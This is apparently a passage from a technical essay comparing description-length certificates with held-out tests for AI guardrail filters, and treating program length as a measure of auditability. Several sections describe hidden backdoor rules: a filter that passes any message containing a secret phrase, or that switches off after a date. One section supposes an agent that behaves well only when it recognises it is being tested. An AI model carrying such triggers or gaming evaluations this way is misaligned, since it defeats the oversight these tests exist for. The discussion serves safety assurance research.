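Mingard, Rees and colleagues investigated whether this preference matters after training, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They weakened it by increasing the spread of the initial weights, then trained networks on Boolean functions of the same kind. Networks with the stronger preference generalised better on simple targets but not on complicated ones. They argue that the preference has to be strong enough to offset the exponential growth in the number of functions with complexity, and that ordinary networks' preference is about that strong.

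These experiments are convincing for small Boolean functions, but nobody can write out an image classifier's answers to every possible image. Valle-Pérez and Louis therefore developed a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training sample. If this probability is 2^(−C), C acts as a description length.

Zhang and Louis tested this bound on two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The bound ranked the three datasets correctly by difficulty and followed the fall in test error as the sample grew. On FashionMNIST it also rose with the share of corrupted labels. A leading PAC-Bayes measure computed from the trained weights gave almost the same values for all three datasets. So a description length for the function appears to predict generalisation better than one for the weights.

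Zhang and Louis acknowledge that their bound cannot rank two networks that differ only in how they were trained. They estimated the probability with a Gaussian process, an idealisation of a very wide network, which gives the same result whichever optimiser the developers use. Like other PAC-Bayes bounds, theirs applies to a randomly drawn network and not necessarily to the deployed one.

### Complexity during delayed generalisation

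Another approach is to follow a single network through training. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples while still getting new ones wrong, then, many training steps later, fairly suddenly starts getting the new ones right. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues studied this in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024). They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Each task has 12,769 possible questions, and the networks trained on 20% or 30% of them.

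To measure a network's complexity, they rounded its weights and replaced its large matrices with simpler approximations, as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set tolerance. Then they compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary compression program. On all four tasks, the compressed size rose while the network memorised and fell as it began to generalise. Without regularisation, the size tended to stay high and the networks never generalised.

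The pattern persisted at several tolerances, but it depended on good compression. Compressing the raw weights produced an almost flat line, and rounding alone missed the rise and fall in some regularised networks. The experiment does not isolate complexity as the cause of generalisation, because regularisation also changes other properties, such as the size of the weights.

Every bound that DeMoss and colleagues computed from these sizes was vacuous. With 20% of the questions, or about 2,550 examples, the penalty reaches 1 at about 7,400 bits, so the network would have to be compressed to less than a kilobyte for a non-vacuous bound. The compressed size was still a useful sign of when a network had begun to generalise, but it gave no guarantee about the error rate.

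### Whether older theory is enough

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-wrote the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that none of this requires a new theory. Much simpler models can also fit noise and still generalise, such as a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that is stronger for higher powers. It can fit random data, but it produces a simple curve when one fits the data. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias. PAC-Bayes and Occam bounds can account for it because their penalty depends on the hypothesis that training selects, not on everything the model could have fitted.

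This seems a good answer to the puzzle of the random labels, and it is consistent with the finding that larger language models can have shorter codes. It is less helpful for ranking networks. If two networks have the same training error but one compresses to three kilobytes and the other to five, the second may still generalise better, because the compressor may have missed some of its structure.

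## Certificates compared with held-out tests, and what both leave out

To find out which of two filters makes fewer mistakes, a developer can label some new messages and count each filter's mistakes. The counts also give an upper limit on each filter's true error rate. So a certificate based on description length is worth computing only if it offers something that this test does not.

### Why a held-out test needs no code length

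Suppose the developers set aside m labelled messages, train a filter on the rest, and run the finished filter on the m messages once. The filter does not depend on those messages, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single filter applies. With probability at least 1 − d,

true error ≤ held-out error + √( ln(1/d) / (2m) ).

The length L no longer appears in the limit, as was also the case for the certificates with priors learned from part of the data. The developers finished the filter before they looked at the m messages, so the filter can be part of the decoder and takes no bits to encode. A filter with billions of retrained weights gets the same limit as one with 32 two-bit adjustments if both make the same number of held-out errors.

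A certificate uses all n examples but pays for L bits, while a test uses only m examples and pays for none. If the filter's error rate is the same on both samples, the test gives the lower limit when

m/n > ln(1/d) / (L ln 2 + ln(1/d)).

For an 80-bit code and d = 0.05, the right-hand side is 3.00/58.45, or about 5%, so holding out 41 of 792 examples would be enough. The share does not depend on n. It falls to 1.4% for a 300-bit code and rises to 20% for an 80-bit code with a failure probability of one in a million.

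Developers lose some of this advantage if they keep testing on the same held-out sample. Suppose they revise the filter twenty times and each time learn only whether the new version passed. There are at most 2^20 sequences of answers, so they could end up with at most 2^20 different filters. The union bound then adds 20 bits. With 1,925 test messages, this raises the penalty from 0.028 to 0.066. Exact scores give developers more information than a pass or a fail, so they can add more bits.

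### Five guardrail models on four benchmarks

Lamb and colleagues compared the two approaches on real safety filters. They adapted five guardrail models to four public benchmarks. The models were two versions of Llama Guard 3 (1 and 8 billion weights) and three of Qwen3Guard (0.6, 4 and 8 billion). Among the benchmarks, Egida contains attempts to trick chatbots into harmful answers, OpenAI Moderation contains user prompts without answers, Aegis 2.0 contains prompts with answers, and BeaverTails contains answers to provocative questions.

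Their most compact adaptor changes each frozen weight matrix W₀ to

W = W₀ + UΣ(vP)Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V describe the four most important directions of W₀, P is a fixed random 4 × 4 matrix, and v is a single trainable number. All the matrices in a layer share one v, which gives the larger Llama Guard the 32 adjustments of the 80-bit code described earlier. After training, the researchers round each v to −1, 0 or 1 times a scale. With a separate 16-bit scale for every layer, the code would take 576 bits instead of 80, and the square-root penalty on 792 examples would be 0.50 instead of 0.19.

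Here are the results for the smaller Llama Guard. The last column comes from putting the test error into the sharper formula for a single fixed filter, kl(test error‖limit) ≤ ln(1/d)/m, with d = 0.05.

| Benchmark | Examples for training and certificate | Certificate | Test examples | Test error | Limit from the test alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 39.4% | 196 | 20.4% | 28.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 29.7% | 336 | 16.4% | 21.7% |
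| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 31.6% | 1,925 | 28.7% | 31.3% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 22.6% | 33,396 | 21.3% | 21.9% |

The certificates are informative, and on the largest benchmark the certificate is only 1.3 percentage points above the test error. But on every benchmark, the held-out test gives a tighter upper limit on the error with at most a quarter as many examples. Adding the 196 Egida test examples to the 792 used for the certificate would have lowered it only to about 37%, assuming the same training error.

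Across all five models, the certificates ranged from 36% to 40% on Egida and from 17% to 23% on BeaverTails. The largest Qwen3Guard had the lowest certificate, 16.9% on BeaverTails, where its test error was 16.2%. On average, rounding to two bits gave the lowest certificates on the two small benchmarks, and rounding to four bits gave the lowest on the two large ones, where saving bits matters less than accuracy.

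Lamb and colleagues also varied the share of training data they held out, from 0.1% to 50%. When the share was very small, the certificate was better, by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. Testing became better at around 10% on those two benchmarks and 1% on Aegis, roughly as the formula above predicts. On BeaverTails, the two limits stayed within 3 points of each other.

They also computed certificates for the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability the filter gives to "unsafe" and the correct answer, written as 1 or 0. A filter that always answered 50% would score 0.25. The five certificates on Egida were between 0.307 and 0.337, which is below the worst possible score of 1 but does not rule out a filter that does worse than always answering 50%. On OpenAI Moderation, four of the five were below 0.25.

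### The price of a short code

The ordinary LoRA adaptors, whose certificates were all vacuous, had lower test errors than the most compact adaptors in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. For the smaller Llama Guard on Egida, the ordinary adaptor got 11.2% of the test examples wrong and the most compact one got 20.4% wrong.

A held-out test can certify the ordinary adaptor too. The researchers picked the best of six settings by its test error, so a valid upper limit on its error has to allow for six candidates. That limit is about 19%, which is lower than the *measured* error of the compact adaptor. A developer who insisted on a certificate based on code length would here have to deploy a filter that makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the ordinary one.

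Lamb and colleagues offer two reasons to want such a certificate anyway. One is that developers can use all their labelled data for training, which matters when labels are scarce. This is true, but scarcity alone does not favour certificates, because the share of the data that must be held out for a test to give the smaller penalty is the same for any sample size. With 100 labelled messages, the penalty is 0.54 for a certificate with an 80-bit code and 0.17 for a test on a held-out half.

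Training on less data also seems to have done little, if any, harm. For the smaller Llama Guard, the researchers compared two ways of choosing among nine versions of the compact adaptor. When they chose by the certificate and could train on all the data, the average test error was 21.7%. When they chose by the error on a held-out tenth of the data and trained on the rest, it was 20.9%. The difference may be due to chance, since these averages cover only four benchmarks. An adaptor with so few adjustable numbers probably does not need every example.

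Their other reason is that a certificate connects the error rate to the filter's structure, whereas a test treats the filter as a black box. They found that shorter adaptors had tighter certificates in almost every comparison. This is weak evidence about real error rates, because length is an input to the certificate formula. In the tests, shorter adaptors mostly had higher error rates.

The theorem gives developers a limit on overfitting before any training. The limit holds for all 80-bit adaptors at once, so trying more versions does not weaken it. That could be useful when an automated process tries thousands of versions and nobody has tracked how often it used the test data. A held-out test seems clearly better for estimating the error of one finished filter, and García-Pérez and colleagues reached the same conclusion for image classifiers.

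### Whether the examples were independent

Neither limit is valid if the frozen guardrail model had already learned from the examples used to compute it. Lamb and colleagues write that they are "not aware" of the benchmarks being in the models' training data. The developers' publications are consistent with this but do not confirm it.

According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3Guard learned from more than 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and some synthetic. The report's description of this data does not mention BeaverTails, Aegis 2.0 or OpenAI Moderation, but it also does not state where the team got the "seed prompts" it started from for each category of harm. The team used these three benchmarks to evaluate its models and to compare versions of its training method. If those comparisons influenced the final design, the model depends slightly on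 the benchmarks even though it never trained on them. This matters most for OpenAI Moderation, which has no separate training and test parts, so the certificate's examples come from the same 1,680 prompts the team used.

Llama Guard raises a more specific concern, because many of the prompts used to train its first version could also be in BeaverTails. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023, *Llama Guard*) trained that version on opening prompts from Anthropic's public collection of people's attempts to provoke harmful answers, with newly generated answers and new labels. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) drew its prompts largely from the same collection, though its answers and labels differ. Lamb and colleagues used the third version of Llama Guard, which may have kept some of the earlier data. Egida is the least worrying case, since its labels appeared in 2025, after Llama Guard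 3.

Any overlap in prompts probably has little effect on these error rates, because the BeaverTails labels concern the answers. But the theorem requires independence from the sample, which nobody has established here. A low test error doesn't establish it either, because the test examples come from the same public sources.

The entries in BeaverTails are also not independent draws. The 333,963 entries contain only 99,734 different question–answer pairs, because more than three people on average labelled each pair and each label is a separate entry. Those pairs were built from only 16,851 prompts. A cautious count would treat each prompt as one example. If nine tenths of the prompts are in the training part, that leaves about 15,000 examples for the certificate. The certificate for the smaller Llama Guard would then rise from 22.6% to about 28%, and the held-out test's limit would rise from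 21.9% to about 24%.

The people who labelled BeaverTails also disagreed. Ji and colleagues report an agreement rate of 81.68% on whether a pair is safe. If this is the chance that two annotators agree about the same pair, it limits how accurate any filter could be. When a share s of the annotators holds the minority view on a pair, two of them disagree with probability 2s(1 − s), which is at most 2s. An average disagreement of 18.3% therefore means that s averages at least 9.2%. Even the best possible filter would contradict about one label in eleven, so part of the certified error comes from disagreement among the annotators.

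### Failures too rare to count

An error rate of 20% is easy to measure. But for some systems a single failure could be a disaster, so developers would like to show that failures are extremely rare.

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one message in a million leads to a failure therefore takes about 3 million trials if none fail, and about 4.7 million if one does.

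A certificate needs more examples than a held-out test. For an 80-bit hypothesis chosen on the same data, the 3.00 becomes 58.45, so certifying the same limit takes about 58 million examples without an error. A shorter code lowers this number, but never below the 3 million that a test needs.

The labels must also be correct. If people disagree about one case in five, a million of their labels cannot establish an error rate of one in a million. Automatic checks can help with unambiguous failures, such as a payment that nobody authorised.

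Testing is harder still when the cases that matter are rare. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is unsafe and the developers want to show that the filter misses fewer than 1% of the unsafe ones. They need about 300 unsafe messages with no misses, which requires a random sample of about 300,000 messages. They could collect unsafe messages deliberately, but the result would apply only to unsafe messages like those they collected.

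Engineers of safety-critical software met the same problem decades ago. A common target for the most critical functions of a passenger aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made the point with a Bayesian calculation. If all failure rates are treated as equally plausible at the start, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify only even odds of surviving the next thousand. Someone who is much more confident than this must be relying on something else, such as the design process or experience with similar systems.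 Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could support claims of failure rates as low as one in a billion hours.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined combining several less reliable programs as an apparent solution. The same idea appeals to people who build AI safeguards. If two filters each miss one unsafe message in 1,000, and their misses are independent, together they miss one in a million. But the filters may well miss the same messages. Testing whether the combination achieves that rate takes about 3 million unsafe messages, as many as for a single filter with the same miss rate.

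Trials are easier to collect for AI systems than for aircraft, because a popular chatbot handles millions of messages a day. The main difficulty is identifying which trials were failures. A failure-rate limit of one in 10,000 therefore seems achievable for failures that are easy to recognise, but a limit of one in a billion seems out of reach with either certificates or held-out tests.

### Cases the sample never contained

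These calculations all assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the sample. We can see how much depends on this by adding one rule to an 80-bit filter, which classifies any message containing a certain two-word phrase as safe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, naming the phrase takes about 27 bits and marking it as an exception takes a few more, so the new filter takes about 110 bits.

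If the phrase appears nowhere in the sample, both filters have the same training error. With 300,567 examples, the rule raises the penalty from 0.0099 to 0.0115, so their certificates are almost identical. A held-out test that lacks the phrase cannot distinguish them. Neither certificate is wrong, because the phrase is so rare under the sampled distribution that the rule hardly affects the true error. But anyone who discovers the phrase can get every unsafe message past the second filter.

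The rule could also depend on a date instead of a phrase. Picking one day out of the next hundred years takes about 15 bits, so a rule that switches the filter off from that day on takes even fewer bits to describe than one that depends on a phrase, and no sample collected before that day can reveal it. If the exception is already present in the frozen model, it adds no bits, because the decoder's length is not counted.

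A training method that searches for the shortest code would favour the filter without the exception by about 30 bits, but ordinary training does not search for the shortest code. A developer who has only the final certificate also cannot tell whether some of its bits encode an exception.

Real filters do much worse on some unfamiliar inputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that the largest Qwen3Guard model correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public sources but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. However, the new set was small, meant to be difficult, and contained far fewer harmless prompts.

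Another possible exception for AI agents is to behave well whenever the situation looks like a test. Such a rule might be short, and no evaluation that the agent recognised would reveal it. Suppose a new version of an agent breaks the rules less often in tests than the old version did, but also writes more often that it is being tested. The new version may simply be better behaved, in deployment as well as in tests, but it would be doubtful that the tests were a fair sample of deployment. More tests of this kind would not remove the doubt, because they would only make the estimate of behaviour under test more precise.

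### Limited shift, fresh labels and monitoring

Solomonoff's bound doesn't require i.i.d. sampling, but nobody can compute it. Practical alternatives still assume a distribution and try to limit or track how it changes.

Mathematically, the simplest is to assume that the change is small. Suppose that no message becomes more than c times as likely as it was when the developers drew the sample. Each message's contribution to the error can then grow by at most a factor of c, so

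new error ≤ c × old error.

Alternatively, suppose that no set of messages gains more than t in total probability. For a loss between 0 and 1, this gives

new error ≤ old error + t.

If the old limit is 5%, a shift with c = 3 raises it to 15%, and one with t = 0.01 raises it to 6%. Both formulas apply whether the old limit comes from a certificate or a test.

The formulas are useful for gradual changes, such as a slightly different mix of topics, but offer little protection against attackers. If a phrase goes from appearing in one message in a million to one in ten, c is 100,000 and the first formula is vacuous. The second allows the error rate to rise by about ten percentage points, which is correct but means that the filter might miss every message with the phrase. Developers also have to know c or t, which they cannot estimate from data collected before the shift.

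The standard remedy for a changed distribution is fresh labelled data, which make the code length irrelevant. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the developers chose the model without using labelled examples from the new distribution, a bound computed on those examples needs no penalty for description length, and only a Hoeffding term remains. With 1,000 fresh examples and d = 0.05, that term is 0.039. Lamb and colleagues point out that recomputing a certificate for a fixed adaptor takes only one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution. But since the adaptor is already fixed, that pass is a held-out test, and including a penalty for description length gains nothing.

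The remaining reply is to keep sampling after deployment. Suppose the developers draw 100 random messages a day from the live system and have people label them. The sample has to include messages that the filter let through, because its most dangerous mistakes are among them. After a week, the developers have 700 labels and a margin of 4.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. If they want a 95% probability that all 52 weekly limits in a year hold, they can divide the 5% failure probability equally among the weeks, which raises the margin to 7.0 points.

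Monitoring of this kind can reveal a large change within days or weeks, and it requires no assumption about how the distribution will change. But it cannot prevent the first failures, and it is slow to find rare ones. A failure that affects one message in 10,000 would turn up in the sample about once every 14 weeks. In that time, a system that handles a million messages a day would fail about 10,000 times.

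## Program length as a measure of how easily a system can be audited

Monitoring reveals a failure only after it has happened, and tests and certificates cover only messages like those in the sample. An auditor who examined the filter itself might avoid both limits. For example, someone who reads the code can notice a rule that lets through every message containing a certain phrase, even if no message has ever contained that phrase.

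This kind of audit is probably easier when the program is shorter, because there are fewer lines to read and less room for unwanted rules. An exception for a two-word phrase takes about 30 bits, so a 110-bit program has room for at most three. But auditability concerns all the work of establishing what a system will do, and reading the program may be only a small part of it.

### Ten instructions and 47 million steps

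A Turing machine is a very simple model of a computer. A head moves along an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1. The machine is always in one of a few states, and a table lists what it does next for each state and each symbol under the head. Here is a machine with five states:

| State | Head on 0 | Head on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
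| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, go to D |
| E | halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

Each of the ten entries has 21 possible values, so there are 21^10 such tables, and naming one takes about 44 bits, little more than half the length of the 80-bit filter adjustment. Yet this machine, started on a tape of zeros, runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts.

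Running the machine on a modern computer confirms in about a second that it halts after some 47 million steps. An auditor who works out what the machine does can show by hand that it halts. The machine builds blocks of ones. A block of 3k ones grows into a block of 5k + 6, a block of 3k + 1 grows into one of 5k + 9, and when the block has 3k + 2 ones the machine soon halts. Starting from nothing, the lengths are 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on up to 12,284, which is 3 × 4,094 + 2. Fourteen lines of arithmetic replace the 47 million steps, but the pattern is not obvious from the machine's table.

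Machines that never halt are harder to audit, because running them can't show that they never halt. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked for the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take before halting, a problem known as the Busy Beaver game. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine above in 1989, but nobody could show until 2024 that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) describe their proof in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They wrote it for Coq, a program that checks formal proofs line by line. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines, which are enough to represent all the others. Programs called deciders handled all but 13 of these, and each of the 13 needed its own proof. One of the 13 settles into a loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps. The proof for another is almost 7,000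 lines long, although that machine's table takes 44 bits, the same as the table for Marxen and Buntrock's machine.

The table for a six-state machine takes about 56 bits. One such machine, nicknamed Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number x with 3x/2 and an odd number x with (3x − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. In the part computed so far, the count of odd numbers is far below that threshold. Blanchard and colleagues report an estimate that, if odd and even numbers turned up like coin tosses from then on, the chance of the machine ever halting would be less than one in 10^224,000,000. But when they published, nobody had proved that it never halts. An auditor could therefore understand every step of this program and still be unable to prove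 that it will never stop.

Antihydra resembles the better-known Collatz rule, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1. Starting from 5, it gives 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. The number 27 takes 111 steps and climbs to 9,232 on the way. According to ProofAtlas, a website for mathematics done with AI, Lech Mazur released a computer-checked proof in September 2026 that a fixed positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln n steps. The number 27 is not among them, since its limit is 34 steps. The full conjecture remained open, and *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026) still described it as a conjecture at the end of November.

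The standard axioms of mathematics do not settle whether some programs halt. One such program is a machine that goes through every possible proof in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does. In May 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published the first explicit machine whose halting cannot be settled in ZF, which had 7,910 states. By August 2025, the smallest known one had 432. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, four improvements in October 2026 reduced the record to 215 states, most of them made or formally checked with the help of AI models. A 215-state table takes about 4,200 bits, fewer than the 7,726 bits of the adaptor that Zhu and colleagues certified for mathematics problems.

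### What Rice's theorem excludes

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it.

If a checker could decide, for every filter, whether it has the property "labels the message *hello* safe", it could also be used to decide whether any program P halts. One could write a filter that runs P and, if P halts, labels every message safe. This filter labels *hello* safe exactly when P halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether every program halts, so no such checker can exist. A similar construction works for any other property of this kind.

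The theorem rules out only a method that always gives an answer and is right about every program. It still allows proofs about particular programs, as well as checkers that sometimes return "don't know", and developers can rewrite a filter until such a checker accepts it. Most of the results in the Busy Beaver proof came from deciders that each settle some machines and leave others undecided. There is now even a complete method for five-state machines started on a blank tape, which is to run the machine for 47,176,870 steps, because one that has not halted by then never will.

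The theorem also does not apply to a system that always finishes and accepts only inputs up to some maximum length, because an auditor could in principle try every input. A language model that reads at most 1,000 tokens and gives one answer is such a system. With GPT-2's vocabulary, it has about 10^4,701 possible inputs of the full length, so a complete check would take too much computation.

### Long programs that are easy to check

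Suppose a filter allows only messages on a list of a million approved ones. At 100 characters each, the list takes about 800 million bits. If an auditor needs ten seconds per entry, the whole list takes about 2,800 hours. The entries don't interact, so a hundred people could divide the list and finish within a week, and a mistake about one entry would affect only one message. The work is predictable because it grows in proportion to the length of the list, whereas nobody knows how much work would be enough for Antihydra.

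Programmers also lengthen programs to make them easier to check. They add comments, descriptive names, declarations of what values a variable may take, tests, and sometimes a formal proof. Deleting all of this would leave the program's behaviour unchanged but make the auditor's work harder.

Taken to its limit, shortening removes everything that a reader could use to confirm what another part of the program means. Let p be the shortest program that produces some output. If a much shorter program q could print p, then "run q, then run what it prints" would be a shorter way to produce the same output, so no such q exists. The text of p therefore has almost no regularity left, and its bits look like coin tosses. In ordinary code, a reader who sees a variable named "price" multiplied by a date will suspect a mistake. In the five-state table above, replacing any entry with another gives an equally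 valid machine, and nothing in the table would show that someone had copied it wrongly. (Beyond a certain size, by Chaitin's theorem, nobody can even prove that a program is the shortest, but compressed files already show the effect.)

Shortening a program helps the auditor when it removes some of the program's tasks. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that LionsOS, an operating system for devices such as payment terminals, has a 569-line driver for a network controller whose Linux driver has 4,775 lines. The LionsOS driver, written by a second-year student, leaves tasks such as sharing the device among several programs to separate modules, which an auditor can examine individually.

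### Adding running time to length

The Busy Beaver champion suggests that a measure of audit effort should include running time. Computer scientists have two well-known measures that do. Leonid Levin defined

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p in bits) + log₂(running time of p),

over all programs p that print x. If one program takes 100 bits and 2^60 steps, and another takes 130 bits and 2^10 steps, their totals are 160 and 140, so the longer, faster program determines Kt. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, because the running time counts towards the total and a search can therefore abandon programs that take too long.

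Charles Bennett's logical depth uses length only to decide which programs to consider. The depth of a string is the shortest running time of any program that prints it and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program, for some s chosen in advance. A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. The results of a million coin tosses are also shallow, because the shortest program has to contain them and can print them directly. A deep string has a short program, but that program and any others nearly as short take a long time to print it.

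Neither Kt nor logical depth corresponds well to the work of an audit. Kt adds only the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. For the five-state busy beaver champion, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, that adds about 25 bits to the 44 bits of its table. Logical depth uses the running time itself, but it is a property of the output rather than the program. The champion's final tape consists mostly of one three-cell pattern repeated 4,095 times. Another program could write that tape quickly without being much longer, so the tape is not especially deep.

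Depth is a better guide than Kt for the approved list. If the messages follow no pattern, the list has a high Kt but a low depth, and it is easy to check. But both measures describe how hard it is to produce one particular output, while an auditor usually wants to know what a program will do on all inputs. The Collatz rule reaches 1 quickly from every small number, so its individual outputs are neither long nor deep, but the difficulty is in proving that it reaches 1 from every positive integer. A program that counts to 2^64 and stops would run for about 585 years at a billion steps a second, but anyone who reads it can tell how it will end. Running time seems a good guide to audit effort only when running a program is the best way to learn what it does.

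### Code size and faults

These examples are extreme, and most software is neither a mathematical puzzle nor a list. In ordinary software, longer pieces of code contain more faults. *Power-laws and the Conservation of Information in discrete token systems* (2012) summarises earlier studies, all of which found that the number of faults grew at least in proportion to the number of lines.

The best-known study of size, *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999; journal version 2001), tested whether other measures of complexity help predict faults once size is taken into account. It examined a large telecommunications system written in C++ and made up of classes, units that combine data with the functions that use it. Researchers had proposed many measures of a class's complexity, such as the number of other classes it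 depends on, and had found that classes with high scores had more faults. El Emam and colleagues found the same, using faults that had caused failures in the field. But when they compared classes of similar size, none of the measures they studied was associated with faults. The measures had apparently predicted faults only because complicated classes tend to be long.

Several later studies found much the same for some or all of the measures they tested, and a survey covering 72 studies found that ranking modules by size alone did as well as most sophisticated prediction models, or better. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Evanco (2003) objected to the method in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, arguing that size is not a confounder because a confounder must causally precede the measure it distorts,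 and many of these measures are available before anyone can count lines. *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015) adds that it makes little sense to ask what happens when dependencies increase while length stays the same, since adding dependencies usually requires more code. These are fair criticisms of the claim that complexity has no effect of its own, but they do not challenge the association between length and faults.

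The association between program length and faults supports a modest version of the claim about short programs. If a system has two faults per thousand lines, removing half of its functions should remove about half of its faults. But the studies compare modules that do different jobs, not shorter and longer versions of the same module, so they provide no evidence that doing the same job in fewer lines makes a program safer. They also count faults rather than measure how hard it would be to establish that there are none.

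Counting lines of code also misses much of the logic in systems built around language models, because developers write that logic as instructions in the prompt. Xu and colleagues tested 52 measures of complexity on 118 components of such systems and compared the scores with records of later repairs and changes. Only ten of the measures still predicted repairs and changes once code size was held fixed. The number of decision branches in the code was almost uncorrelated with them (0.06), but the equivalent count for the prompt had a correlation of 0.27. In one pair of components with nearly the same amount of code, the one with the more elaborate prompt had needed three times as many bug fixes.

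### A kernel with a proof

The strongest case for short programs comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart, so a fault in it can compromise everything else. In 2009, seL4's developers completed a machine-checked proof that 7,500 of its 8,700 lines of C code did what a formal specification required. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* lists the proof's length as 200,000 lines. The developers found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through testing and early use and 144 during verification.

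The proof was therefore about 27 times as long as the code it covered. According to microkerneldude's *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025), such ratios are misleading because proofs do not grow in proportion to code. In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) examined 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and a public archive of proofs, and found that proof size grew with the square of the size of the formal statement being proved. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) add that the length of seL4's specification is proportional to the length of its code, and that the effort of writing a proof is proportional to the proof's length. These results suggest that a kernel twice as long would take about four times as much work to verify.

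Heiser calls this a strong incentive to keep a kernel small. Mainstream kernels are about a thousand times as long as a microkernel like seL4, so by the same rule they would take a million times as much work. Splitting such a system into a thousand parts would in theory reduce the work to a thousand times that of the microkernel, but Heiser considers this estimate highly optimistic because the parts would need additional specifications for how they interact.

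The rule describes the average for one kind of proof. Klein and colleagues got a good fit only after removing unnecessary detail from the statements, and a wider study of the archive found the pattern in about 50 of roughly 200 entries, mostly those on software verification. They also point out that Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state but took centuries to prove, and that a program's correctness can depend on a theorem like it. Code length seems to predict how much effort verification takes when the program's job is mathematically simple, as it is for most of a kernel.

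Even with the proof, an auditor has to examine what it assumes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions, which include the following:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (for one family of processors) and 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model describes, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly.
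- Secrets leak only through channels that the model includes, which leaves out differences in timing.
- The proof checker has checked this proof correctly.

The compiler is no longer on the list for some processors, because an automatic tool now checks its output. Heiser adds that the proof covers only single-core configurations. The list is explicit and still far less to examine than the whole kernel. But seL4 is small partly because it provides no file system, networking or device drivers. Any product that uses it needs these, and they need a separate audit.

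### The training script and the weights

A learned network has at least two descriptions of very different lengths. A training script of 2,000 lines takes perhaps 640,000 bits. A model with eight billion 16-bit weights takes 128 billion bits, or 200,000 times as many. If training is exactly reproducible, the script, its random seed and the training data determine every weight. An auditor might therefore treat the network as a short program and read the script.

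The training script can show which behaviour the developers rewarded, whether they kept the sample used for a certificate out of the training data, and whether they deliberately trained the network to make an exception. But it reveals little about what the finished network does. The same script can produce a network that classifies new images well or, if the training labels are random, one that can only guess. The difference comes from the data, which can be longer than the weights, so a description that includes the data is often long.

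Even with both the script and the data, an auditor would have to run the training to learn how the network treats a particular message, and would then be left with the weights. The script is like the five-state table, which determines 47 million steps without displaying them. Qiu and colleagues' requential code also makes the description shorter but slower to decode, since the reader has to repeat the training to recover the network. An auditor can also learn little about a system's behaviour from a small adaptor on a large base model, since most of what the system can do is in the base model.

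An auditor who wants to know how a network will behave has to study its weights, either directly or by testing the network. To check whether the developers trained it as they claim, the auditor has to read the training script and confirm that it produced those weights. For a large model, this confirmation means repeating an expensive computation or trusting the developers' records.

### Proofs about small networks

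Reading a network's billions of weights one by one would reveal almost nothing. Mechanistic interpretability attempts to work out from the weights how a network computes its answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tests whether such understanding reduces the computation needed to prove something about a network.

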